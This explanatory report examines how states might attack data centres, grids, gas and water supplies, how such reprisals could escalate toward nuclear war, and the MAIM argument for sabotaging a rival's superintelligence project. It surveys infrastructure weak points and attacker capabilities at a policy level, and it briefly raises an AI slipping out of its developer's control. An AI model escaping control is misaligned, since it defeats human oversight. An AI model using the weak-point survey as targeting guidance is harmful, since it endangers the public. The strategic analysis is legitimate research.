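# Reprisals against data centres and energy systems, and how they could escalate

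## What data centres, reprisals and escalation are

Data centres are buildings that house the computers on which banks, governments, websites and artificial intelligence depend. Companies now build the largest of them mainly to create and operate AI models, and the United States has more of these than any other country. A hostile state might attack such sites, or the power stations and lines that supply them, to retaliate for an American strike on its own computing centres, to gain an advantage in a war about something else, or to slow an AI project it fears, as the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) thesis predicts rival states will do. The United States would then have to decide how to respond, as would the attacker in turn, and the exchange could stay small or escalate towards the use of nuclear weapons. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates,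 which gave governments a real case to reason from. Most of the vocabulary for such exchanges dates from the Cold War.

### Inside an AI data centre

From outside, a data centre looks like a plain warehouse. Inside are long halls of server racks, with power and cooling equipment to keep them running, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute. Electricity normally comes from the local grid. If the grid fails, batteries supply power immediately until industrial generators take over.

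AI data centres differ from older ones mainly in their chips and in how tightly operators pack them. Ordinary servers run on central processing units (CPUs), which are general-purpose chips. AI work needs graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do many simple calculations at once. According to Vogt and Kollars, a CPU rack draws five to fifteen kilowatts, while an AI rack draws more than a hundred. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so AI data centres need a lot of cooling equipment, and some big sites use up to five million gallons of water a day. Fast network links connect the chips so that thousands of them can work on one job. Engineers call the total processing capacity "compute".

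Compute has two main uses, training models and running them. During training, chips process enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, often for months. The chips must exchange results throughout, so the hardware has to work almost as a single machine. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, means using those numbers to answer requests. Each request occupies only a small group of chips, and a company can spread its users over many sites. A site may do both kinds of work at once, so destroying it could interrupt a research project, a service with millions of users, or both.

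The comparison of a single site with a city is fair, but the figures need adjusting. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which the research group compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements, puts the largest site at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The figure for the site is its capacity rather than its actual use, and it leaves out cooling. Epoch AI usually adds about a fifth for a big operator's cooling and other overheads, and reports that sites typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity. On those figures, the largest site would use something like 750 to 1,000 megawatts, which is still comparable to San Diego. The estimates are rough, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

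Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the largest training run so far at a little over a hundred megawatts, about twenty times what GPT-3 needed in 2020. Sites are growing faster than most infrastructure, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that AI data centres in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average American power generation but would be around 90% of Britain's, which helps to explain why so few countries can host many of these sites.

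Data centres are also expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The racks therefore hold about two-thirds of a finished site's value, and the land, building and electrical plant make up the rest.

Private companies own most of this hardware, but its users are both civilian and military. An article from Georgia Tech describes how American forces have used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis, usually through a secure part of Amazon's cloud, while other Amazon data centres carry films, news and government services. A facility that serves civilian and military users at once is called dual-use. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a particular building is dual-use.

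### Reprisals in ordinary speech and in law

In everyday English, a reprisal is any harmful act done in response to another. Merriam-Webster's first definition of *reprisal* is "a retaliatory act", and a later one gives an older sense from international law, the use of force short of war in response to damage or loss.

In the modern law of war, the word has a much narrower meaning. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines a reprisal as an act that would normally break that law but is exceptionally lawful because the enemy broke the law first and the act is meant to make the enemy stop breaking it. A wartime strike on the military airfield from which an attack came is therefore not a reprisal, because the law already permits attacks on military airfields. Revenge does not qualify either. The law sets strict conditions for the few reprisals it still allows.

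"In kind" also has two meanings. For lawyers, as Crimes of War explains, a reprisal is in kind if it violates the same rule as the original offence or a closely related one. Strategists use the term for a reply against the same type of target, or at the same level of harm. Suppose one state unlawfully bombs a civilian data centre and the other responds by unlawfully bombing a civilian waterworks. A lawyer could call the second attack a reprisal in kind, because both attacks break the rule that protects civilian objects. A strategist would not, and might worry that the second state had chosen a different type of target.

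Strategic writing mostly uses "reprisal" in its ordinary sense, but it shares one idea with the law. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "the essence of reprisal is an action that had been withheld", in a passage that appears in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). A state can therefore threaten to destroy its enemy's data centres only while it is still leaving them alone.

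### Escalation and deterrence

Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, define escalation in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. The first missile strike on a homeland is an example of such a threshold. Dropping more bombs of the same kind on the same front may not count as escalation.

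Morgan and colleagues use the term inadvertent escalation for cases where a state acts intentionally but doesn't realise that its opponent will see the act as an escalation. In 1995, for example, NATO planners attacked an air-defence target in western Bosnia with cruise missiles, which they had not yet used in that campaign. They chose the missiles for practical reasons, but Serbian leaders saw their use as a major escalation. Morgan and colleagues distinguish this from deliberate escalation, where a state knowingly crosses a line, and from accidental escalation, such as when a bomber hits the wrong building. Attacks on data centres could easily cause inadvertent escalation, because the attacker might regard a server hall as commercial property while the victim regards it as part of its military capability.

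Strategists also distinguish between vertical and horizontal escalation. Vertical escalation makes a conflict more intense, for instance through new weapons or more frequent attacks. Horizontal escalation spreads it to more places, such as a neutral country or a second ocean. Morgan and colleagues class attacks on new kinds of target as vertical, though a war that moves from warships to data centres has also widened in the ordinary sense of the word. A missile strike on an American data centre during a war in the western Pacific would be both vertical and horizontal, and Morgan and colleagues doubt that the labels explain much in such cases.

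Deterrence tries to prevent an act by convincing the adversary that it would end up worse off. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return, such as answering an attack on computing centres with an attack on something the adversary values. Deterrence by denial reduces the expected gain. If air defences stop most missiles, or if a company can quickly move its work elsewhere, the attack achieves too little to be worth its risks. Punishment is easier to announce, but it works only if the adversary believes the threat. An adversary that cares more about the dispute than the United States does will accept more harm, and it may doubt that Washington would accept the consequences of carrying out the threat. Morgan and colleagues therefore advise governments to back threats with visible means of denial. They add that governments should reward restraint, since an adversary that expects to be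 attacked whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

### Kahn's ladder

The best-known picture of escalation is the ladder that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, set out in *On Escalation* (1965). Kahn had earlier written that escalation would probably run out of control. According to Prospect, the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis had since suggested that leaders could manage a confrontation step by step. Rosenblatt (1965) reviewed the book in *On War and Violence, Real and Abstract*. He counted forty-four rungs and six thresholds on the ladder, and compared Kahn's metaphors to smoked glass for looking at the sun.

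The bottom rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which governments use the language of crisis without quite meaning it. The top rung is "spasm" war, in which they fire all their weapons. Kahn thought a conflict could skip rungs or stop climbing. In a passage reprinted by the Hudson Institute, he called the ladder a list of options and wrote that it shows many paths from a small crisis to all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed".

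A contest in risk-taking drives escalation. Kahn (1970), in *The Concept of Escalation*, observed that either side in a limited conflict could usually win by raising its effort a little, if the other did not match it. The extra effort is often small compared with what the side would gain by winning. Fear of the other side's reaction holds each side back, so the advantage goes to whichever seems more willing to run the risk.

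An attack on a data centre could fit at least two rungs of Kahn's ladder, judging by his own descriptions, which Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces. Rung 8 covers harassing acts of violence through clandestine or unattributed channels, which would include anonymous sabotage. Rung 28 covers "exemplary attacks against property" in the enemy's homeland, and Kahn's examples are bridges, dams and uranium enrichment plants, the costly industrial installations of his day. The two are twenty rungs apart, although the physical damage could be the same. Rung 28 also stands above the first deliberate use of nuclear weapons, at rung 21, because Kahn assumed that a power willing to strike the other's homeland in this way would already be fighting a nuclear war. A state with accurate conventional missiles can now do the damage of rung 28 without having passed rung 21, and the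 ladder does not show how the victim would rank such an attack.

Morgan and colleagues object more generally to comparing escalation to climbing a ladder. Climbing takes effort and doesn't happen by accident, whereas wars often escalate by mistake and are easier to escalate than to calm. They prefer the image of people crossing a steep mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

### Schelling's tacit limits

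Most wars stop short of the worst, even if escalation is easy. One possible reason is that enemies can settle on limits without discussing them, as Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960). He asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone they couldn't communicate with. An absolute majority of his small sample, most of it probably from around New Haven, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When asked for a time, nearly all chose noon. In another puzzle, two opposing commanders each had to draw a line on a map for their troops to hold, and any overlap meant a fight. Fourteen people on each side drew the line along the river, while the fifteen who didn't produced fourteen different lines.

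These people were helped by a feature of the situation that each could expect the other to notice. Schelling thought that limits in war work in the same way, and therefore have to be differences of kind rather than degree. His chief example is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies refrained from using against each other in the Second World War. "Some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, whereas "no gas" needed no explaining. In the Korean War, the distinction between atomic and other weapons served as a limit of this kind, as did the Yalu River on the Chinese border. A side may keep to such a limit even if it is unfair to them, because once it breaks there may be no time to find another.

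Schelling was careful not to overstate his argument, which indicates where enemies might find a limit but not how likely they are to find one. "No data centres" would be a less clear limit than "no gas", although it sounds as simple, because gas is easy to recognise and a building that holds both a bank's records and a military model is harder to classify.

### Three replies to one attack

Suppose the United States and a nuclear-armed rival are fighting at sea over an island, but neither has yet struck the other's territory. The rival then destroys a large AI campus in the American interior with conventional missiles, killing a dozen people on the night shift. A company loses a half-finished model and tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and military analysts lose a tool they were using. The president's advisers disagree about what to do.

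One proposes replying in kind by destroying a computing campus of about the same size in the rival's country, also with conventional missiles. Schelling noticed that governments tend to answer "in the same currency", and such a reply is attractive because the rival can see what it is for and where it ends. The use of gas in the First World War is a rough precedent. Morgan and colleagues note that once Germany had used it, neither side saw the Allies' own use as much of a further escalation. But the rival may have no campus of that size, or may care less about the one it has. The president would then have to choose between leaving the attack unanswered and crossing some other threshold, which Morgan and colleagues call an escalation dilemma.

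Another adviser wants a conventional reply against other targets, perhaps the base that launched the missiles, a port or a refinery. This could do more for the war effort, since destroying the base would prevent further launches from it. Schelling's theory counts against this option. An attack sets a precedent for where and what to strike, and if the reply hits a different type of target in a different place, the enemy has little basis for guessing the new limits. The enemy could at least see why the launching base was hit, but might take a strike on a refinery as the start of a campaign against the whole economy.

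The last adviser argues for a nuclear reply, or for the threat of one. The two are far apart on Kahn's escalation ladder, which puts nuclear ultimatums at rung 16, five rungs below the first deliberate use. A threat is easy to make, but the rival may not believe that the United States would risk its cities because of a dozen deaths and a hall of chips. If the threat fails, the president must carry it out or back down. Kahn thought the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them was clearer and easier to understand than any other in war, and he expected two or three uses to weaken it until it was no longer a strong barrier. Schelling asked, "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" because he was unsure where anyone would stop after the first.

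## What an adversary could reach in the United States

The rival in the example above destroyed a campus deep in the American interior with conventional missiles. Few states could try that today. Russia has conventional missiles that could reach parts of the country, China has some and is probably developing more, and Iran has none. All three can act through computer networks or hired agents. An attacker can also stop a data centre without hitting it, because every large site depends on outside supplies of power, fuel and water.

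### Where the computing is

The United States has 5,427 data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but AI computing is done in far fewer places. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres, most of them American, whose hardware has a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Texas has fifteen of these sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each.

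Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Within the United States, though, no single site dominates. Epoch AI's data page lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest, at 1,246 megawatts. Epoch AI's November ranking had put it at about 946 megawatts, behind an Amazon site, but the difference is within Epoch AI's margin of error for such estimates. The chips at Colossus 2 are equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip analysts use as a unit of AI compute. Companies had bought the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch AI analysis. They have bought many more since, so the largest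 campus must hold less than 8% of the world's AI compute, and the five largest together less than a quarter.

The largest AI data centre may hold a smaller share of the world's AI compute in 2028, even as it grows. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* projects that the record for one site will rise from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028. The world total has more than tripled every year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If that pace continues, the total will grow faster than the largest site. Much of the compute elsewhere is hard to find. Epoch AI's tracked sites accounted for only about 26% of world AI compute in March 2026, and most of the remainder is probably in smaller or older data centres.

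Northern Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the world, according to Utility Dive. Many of them do ordinary cloud work rather than AI training, but they share an electricity network. By December 2024, Dominion, the local utility, had contracts to supply data centres with 40 gigawatts, 88% more than five months earlier, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. Much of that is for unbuilt sites. Virginia might matter more to an attacker who wanted to disrupt banks, websites and government offices than to one who wanted to stop one company's training run, who would look to the new campuses in Texas or the Midwest.

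### Power, gas and water

A big data centre campus takes its electricity from high-voltage lines through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and a buyer may wait years for one. Many of the power stations that feed those lines burn natural gas, and some campuses have their own gas turbines because the grid cannot supply them soon enough. A campus that generates its own power relies less on the grid, but it becomes more dependent on a gas pipeline. Backup generators can supply power during an outage, but only for as long as someone can deliver fuel.

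Cooling water also comes from outside the site. *Securing the Stack* (2026), by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, puts a medium-sized data centre's use at about 110 million gallons a year. The supplier is usually a municipal utility or a rural cooperative with few computer specialists. The paper also notes that federal policy divides critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors, each with a responsible agency. Data centres are not one of these sectors, so no federal agency is responsible for a campus together with its power and water.

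These suppliers also serve other customers. A substation that feeds a computing campus may also feed a hospital, and a water plant serves the town around it. An attack on a supplier could therefore harm far more people than an attack on the server halls, even if the attacker only wanted to stop the computers.

### How trouble spreads between data centres and the grid

Data centres can disturb the grid as well as suffer from its failures. On the evening of 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia and caused a series of brief voltage dips. The grid's protective systems worked correctly, but nearby data centres reacted to the dips by switching to backup power, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared without warning. Data Center Dynamics counted sixty data centres that dropped off the grid.

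NERC's *Incident Review* of January 2025 explains why this worried engineers. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces the reliability rules for the high-voltage grid. Operators have to match generation to demand from moment to moment. When a large block of demand suddenly disappears, power stations are producing too much, so frequency and voltage rise. A large enough rise can damage equipment or set off further disconnections. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a big power station, but not for losing this much demand at once.

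NERC's account is milder than that of Data Center Dynamics, which wrote that Virginia had narrowly avoided power cuts. The frequency settled in about four minutes, and the voltage never reached a level that threatened reliability, although operators had to bring it down. Most of the data centres stayed on backup power for hours because staff had to reconnect them by hand. Their computers probably kept running throughout, which made the event more of a problem for the grid than for computing.

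A similar event followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in thirteen eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand that morning, nearly 4% of its total and the most it has ever lost in this way. After a line in northern Virginia failed mechanically, almost 3,000 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused about 1,100 megawatts more to disconnect. Operators restored the balance in nine minutes, within the thirty that the rules allow, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. The chairman of its operating committee said that the data centres were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early.

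All three events were accidents, and they show that damage at one point can spread to places that were not hit. The grid absorbed them, though, so they don't show that an attack on a line or a data centre would black out a region. The spread matters for escalation because an attacker who meant to interrupt one site might disturb the supply of several states, and the victim could reasonably assume that the attacker intended the whole effect.

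Regulators have moved quickly by their own standards. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists a task force in August 2024 and an alert in September 2025 that recommended better practices. The replies to that alert disappointed NERC, which wrote in *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert of the most serious kind, that grid companies generally lacked sufficient processes for dealing with the risk. The new alert set out seven "essential actions", such as collecting better data on how data centres behave, and gave the companies until August to report on them. But Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) points out that the companies face no penalty for failing to carry out the actions.

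Binding rules are coming. Six days before the July 2026 event, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) required NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. FERC is the federal energy regulator, and its approval gives NERC's rules legal force. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the draft had passed its final ballot and would cover computing loads of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage connections. NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). PJM had warned in August that the first set of standards would not specify how large a disturbance a data centre must tolerate before it disconnects. That rule, which is the most relevant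 to what happened in Virginia, should follow in 2027. The standards deal with faults and poor design, and would not protect a substation from deliberate attack.

### Cyber access already in place

China has the best-documented foothold in American infrastructure. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that Chinese state hackers, whom Western analysts call Volt Typhoon, had kept access to communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. According to the American Security Project, the FBI identified about 200 compromised organisations, including thirteen gas pipeline operators. The hackers spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility that supplies electricity and water. Most of these victims are the kinds of company that data centres depend on, not data centre owners.

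In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lin (2026) distinguished such a group from hackers who steal data and leave. He said the group stays to learn how a network works, how its owners would restore it and what the network would be worth in a crisis. Lin heads a technology company and may benefit from presenting the threat as grave, but he thought China would more probably aim for "selective paralysis" than general destruction. That would mean enough disruption to slow American forces and divide the attention of their leaders.

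American intelligence agencies have been similarly measured. In their 2025 threat assessment, they said that China might consider aggressive cyber operations against infrastructure if it believed a major war was imminent. In the 2026 edition, which Lin also quotes, they said that American intervention in a war over Taiwan would probably bring "significant but recoverable disruptions" to transport. Recovering from a cyberattack that switches off a pump or a breaker may take hours or days, because the equipment usually survives.

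Volt Typhoon's access is documented, but its effect in wartime can only be estimated, because the group is not publicly known to have switched anything off and can't test most of its options without revealing them. An attacker loses access when an owner finds the intrusion or replaces the system, so a state that has spent years acquiring it may feel some pressure to use it early in a war.

Russia has gone further in Ukraine, where its hackers cut off electricity to parts of the country for hours at a time in 2015 and 2016. Those attacks show that a state can use its access to a power grid's systems to cause a blackout. Iran has done less in the United States. In November 2023 hackers from its Revolutionary Guard broke into a controller at a Pennsylvania water authority, put a message on its screen and forced staff to run the system by hand, as the American Security Project recounts. Data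 centres can also be attacked. In 2024 hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed to have all but destroyed one that served Russian military and energy customers. If the claim is true, they probably destroyed data and software rather than the building.

### Sabotage through hired agents

A state can also pay someone already in the country to carry out an attack. Russia has done this repeatedly in Europe. In 2025 a British court jailed a group of men who had set fire to a London warehouse holding goods for Ukraine. They had acted for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. Iran has hired criminals in the United States, though for murder, and in the same year a New York jury convicted two men of accepting its money to kill a dissident journalist in Brooklyn. Both states have shown that they can recruit people to commit violence in a Western city, and a data centre is an easier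 target than a guarded person.

Attacks on American data centres have so far had domestic causes, where the cause is known. The American Security Project describes opponents of AI throwing homemade explosives at equipment outside data centres, and it expects physical attacks to come more often from Americans than from foreign agents. That would make it easier for a foreign state to hide its role in an attack, since investigators might suspect activists first. Nobody has a good count of intrusions, because owners have no general duty to report them. Federal rules require background checks for staff at AI data centres only where a site handles government work.

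One or two saboteurs could cause an expensive interruption but would struggle to destroy a campus of many separate buildings. The method suits a state that wants to delay a rival's AI project or send a warning without admitting to it, but not one that wants to stop the project for long.

### Conventional missiles

Until recently, China had few options for striking the American mainland that were more severe than a cyberattack but short of a nuclear missile. In *No Sanctuary* (2023), Kim and Colby argued that new weapons were filling this gap. Their study covered only China and the following ten years. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored it, and Elbridge Colby became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025.

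Kim and Colby divided the threat by how often China could strike. In an early strike, China would launch from ships, submarines or bases that it had put within range before the war began. A merchant ship could carry missiles hidden in shipping containers. Such a strike could be large, but it would probably happen only once, because American forces would then destroy or expel whatever had launched it. For repeated strikes, China would need long-range bombers or intercontinental missiles launched from its own territory. These strikes could continue through a war, but each shot would cost far more and China would have fewer of them. Kim and Colby expected China to use both kinds of strike together if it could.

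Chinese companies had shown container-launched missiles at air shows in 2016 and 2022, and Russia had marketed a similar system. This establishes that the idea is technically workable and that Chinese industry is interested. It doesn't establish that the Chinese navy has put such missiles on merchant ships, and Kim and Colby did not say it had. The Center for a New American Security ran the two war games they cite, which included Chinese strikes on Hawaii and the continental United States. The games are weaker evidence than a Chinese plan would be, because they show what American experts think plausible.

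The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese forces are more cautious about hardware. The 2023 edition said that China may be exploring conventional missiles of intercontinental range, which would let it threaten the whole United States without nuclear weapons. The reports also describe the DF-27, a newer missile that can carry conventional or nuclear warheads and has an estimated range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. At that range it could reach Alaska, Hawaii and perhaps part of the north-western mainland, but not Texas, Ohio or Virginia. The edition of December 2025 said that China's build-up had made the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable". Lin quotes its description of China's main operating concept, which is to find and exploit weak points across the American military system. Those weak points could include a data centre that processes military intelligence.

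A data centre would have to compete with other targets, however. Kim and Colby note that 85% of American combat power is in the continental United States. Their main list of likely targets covers logistics, command, long-range forces, communications and space, with no separate category for data centres. A commander with a few dozen missiles of sufficient range would have strong reasons to fire them at bombers and ports, whose loss would affect the fighting within days. American forces have come to rely on commercial AI since 2023, so data centres may rank higher now, but China would still have to value hitting one more than hitting a bomber base.

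Russia is better placed than China in one respect, because it already has long-range conventional cruise missiles in service and has fired them at Ukraine from bombers and ships since 2022. The same bombers also patrol near Alaska. Russia could therefore strike some targets in North America with the weapons it has, though it has used up many of these missiles in Ukraine and would have to send aircraft or submarines within range. Iran's missiles and drones can reach American companies' data centres in the Gulf, as they did in March 2026, but no known Iranian weapon can cross an ocean. Any of the three countries could get round the problem of range by launching from a ship or from inside the United States, though this is still speculation. Ukraine did something similar in June 2025, when it used smuggled drones to attack bombers at bases deep inside Russia.

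| Means | China | Russia | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber access to infrastructure | Demonstrated in the US; destructive use there only assessed | Blackouts demonstrated in Ukraine; similar effects in the US only assessed | Demonstrated in the US on a small scale |
| Hired agents | Speculative for sabotage in the US | Demonstrated in Europe | Demonstrated in the US for a murder plot, but not for sabotage |
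| Conventional missiles launched from home territory, aircraft or warships | Alaska, Hawaii and perhaps the north-west assessed; the rest of the mainland speculative | Weapons demonstrated in Ukraine; reach to parts of North America assessed | No known weapon with the range |
| Missiles or drones launched covertly nearby | Speculative, though companies have displayed container launchers | Speculative, though companies have marketed container launchers | Speculative |

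China and Russia could also hit any data centre with a nuclear missile, or disrupt electronics over a large area with a nuclear burst at high altitude, but either would start a nuclear war.

### What stands in the way

Data-centre owners spend heavily on security against intruders. Fences, guards and locked doors slow a person down until someone can respond, and monitoring software does much the same against a hacker. These measures are designed for attackers who have to get in. A missile or armed drone arrives from above within minutes, or even seconds, of being noticed, and the guards have nothing to stop it with. American law generally forbids private companies to shoot down aircraft, including drones, so even a rich owner could not simply buy its own defences.

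Backup equipment has a similar limit. Operators install spare generators, cooling units and power supplies so that one failure doesn't stop the site. The spares usually stand on the same campus because engineers expect parts to fail one at a time, so a large explosion could destroy the original and the spare together. Copies of the work at a distant site would survive, but operators would have to keep many chips idle.

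Stopping missiles is therefore the government's job, but its few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California were built to stop a small ballistic-missile attack, chiefly from North Korea. Kim and Colby wrote that these defences were not meant for a larger and more sophisticated attack by a power such as China. Cruise missiles are a separate problem because they fly low and ground radars detect them late. In 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield, Golden Dome, to also stop advanced missiles from major powers, but it is unfinished. Kim and Colby also warned against devoting too much to homeland defence, because the aircraft and interceptors used there would be unavailable in the western Pacific, where they expected China to try to win the war.

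The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs at least another $2 billion of cyber and physical defences for its AI infrastructure by 2030. That would pay for many guards, sensors and security engineers, but it would protect perhaps two places from air attack, because a single Patriot air-defence battery costs about $1 billion with its missiles.

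## Why a state might attack AI infrastructure

A state might attack a rival's AI infrastructure to weaken forces that rely on commercial computing, to make a war painful for business and the public, or to stop the rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first two motives arise in wars that have started over something else, but fear of superintelligence could start a war by itself. The attacker's motive affects which sites it most wants to hit. Defenders would have to guess which sites those are when placing air defences, because two Patriot batteries, for example, cannot cover dozens of AI campuses.

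### Weakening an enemy's forces

Companies known for e-commerce, social networks and search have become "close collaborators with militaries", according to The Intercept (2026). Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, treat AI data centres as key terrain, a military term for ground that gives a marked advantage to whoever holds it. An enemy that destroyed the right data centre might slow intelligence analysis or strike planning when hours matter.

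It is difficult for an attacker to identify which data centres an enemy's military uses, as the Gulf attacks of March 2026 showed. American forces reportedly kept using Anthropic's Claude during Operation Epic Fury, their campaign against Iran, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, presumed that this work relied on Amazon data centres. But federal rules require cloud contractors to keep military data inside the United States, unless it is held on Pentagon premises or an official has approved an exception. Just Security knew of no such approval for the Gulf, and of no public report that any state in the conflict had used data centres there for storage or AI processing. Iran may have had more information than was public, or it may have been guessing.

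The storage rule keeps American military data away from Iranian drones, but it also means that an enemy who wants to destroy that data has to attack American soil. In a war over Taiwan, the data centres of most military value would therefore also be the ones that China could attack only at the greatest risk of escalation.

The military benefit might also be brief, because a cloud company that loses one site may be able to move an analyst's work to another within hours. An attack on one data centre therefore makes most sense as part of a larger attack on communications and command during a battle.

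### Imposing economic pain

A state can also attack data centres to coerce the victim, in Schelling's sense of the word. Data centres are expensive and many people depend on them, so the threat of further damage puts pressure on the victim. The victim has to know who is responsible and what would make the attacks stop, which gives an attacker with this motive reason to claim the attack. A saboteur who only wants to delay an AI project may prefer to keep the attack secret.

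A state might attack AI infrastructure in a third country to put pressure on its enemy's allies. Iran's Revolutionary Guard gave a military reason for hitting Amazon's sites, but Georgia Tech also raises the possibility that Iran was putting pressure on America's allies. Gulf governments have spent years attracting foreign technology companies, so they have good reason to want an end to any war that frightens those companies away.

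The loss of hardware alone would have little effect on the American economy. Destroying a one-gigawatt campus would cost less than 0.2% of what the country produces in a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt. It would hurt the owner and its investors badly, but most people would notice only if their bank or hospital lost its computers.

### Stopping a rival's superintelligence

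In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence alone. The rival could use huge numbers of AIs as scientists to invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might find a way to disable other states' nuclear forces. Nobody could hold it to a promise to behave well once it had superintelligence. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies.

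Other powers would therefore have a reason to wreck such a project before it succeeded, and they have the means. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the thesis, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too big and too hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. If every leading project is open to sabotage, no state can count on winning a race, and each may prefer to hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

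Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arranged the possible measures as a ladder. A state would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival was building. It could then try covert sabotage, which makes a project go wrong without revealing that anyone has interfered. If that wasn't enough, it could move to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that serve them, and then to physical strikes, though the three thought these would probably be unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities, in which the state threatens things unrelated to AI. This ladder is much shorter than Kahn's, but its last step leads into the broader escalation ladder the two powers already share, which includes nuclear steps.

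The event most likely to make a state escalate is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. Rivals might then be unable to catch up with a country that was only a few months ahead. The idea is also part of AI companies' own plans. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

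### Delaney's three premises

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that states are already in this position and that they should try to keep it stable. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separated the two claims and mainly tested the first, a prediction that Delaney reduced to three premises. First, China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Second, China will attack American AI projects to prevent this. Third, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney cast the United States as the leader for simplicity, and the roles could be reversed. Russia could also take China's place, and may have a stronger motive because it cannot hope to compete in AI.

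**China expects to be disempowered (about 70%).** Delaney defines disempowerment as the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power. The size of the American lead matters more than which country reaches a particular milestone first. China has little to fear if it stays nearly level, but a great deal to fear if automated research turns a small American lead into a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that no rival could put up serious military resistance. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American progress closely, and thinks the change would probably take months or years, long enough for China to notice.

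Nuclear weapons are his main reason for doubt. Even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every Chinese warhead, and dozens might survive for China to launch in return. Chinese officials may also see AI differently. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Another school expects progress to come from robots and self-driving cars rather than from larger language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A government that holds the first view would see an American lead as a serious commercial problem, but hardly as a reason to risk war. Delaney gives 70% because he expects China's awareness to grow as AI improves. The same scepticism could mean that China realises late what is happening and has less time to choose a mild response.

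Delaney puts the probability that China acts against American AI development at about 60%, counting only attacks that delay it by at least six months. He lists possible actions from cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, through the assassination of researchers and conventional missile strikes, to nuclear attacks, and he thinks their likelihood falls steeply in that order.

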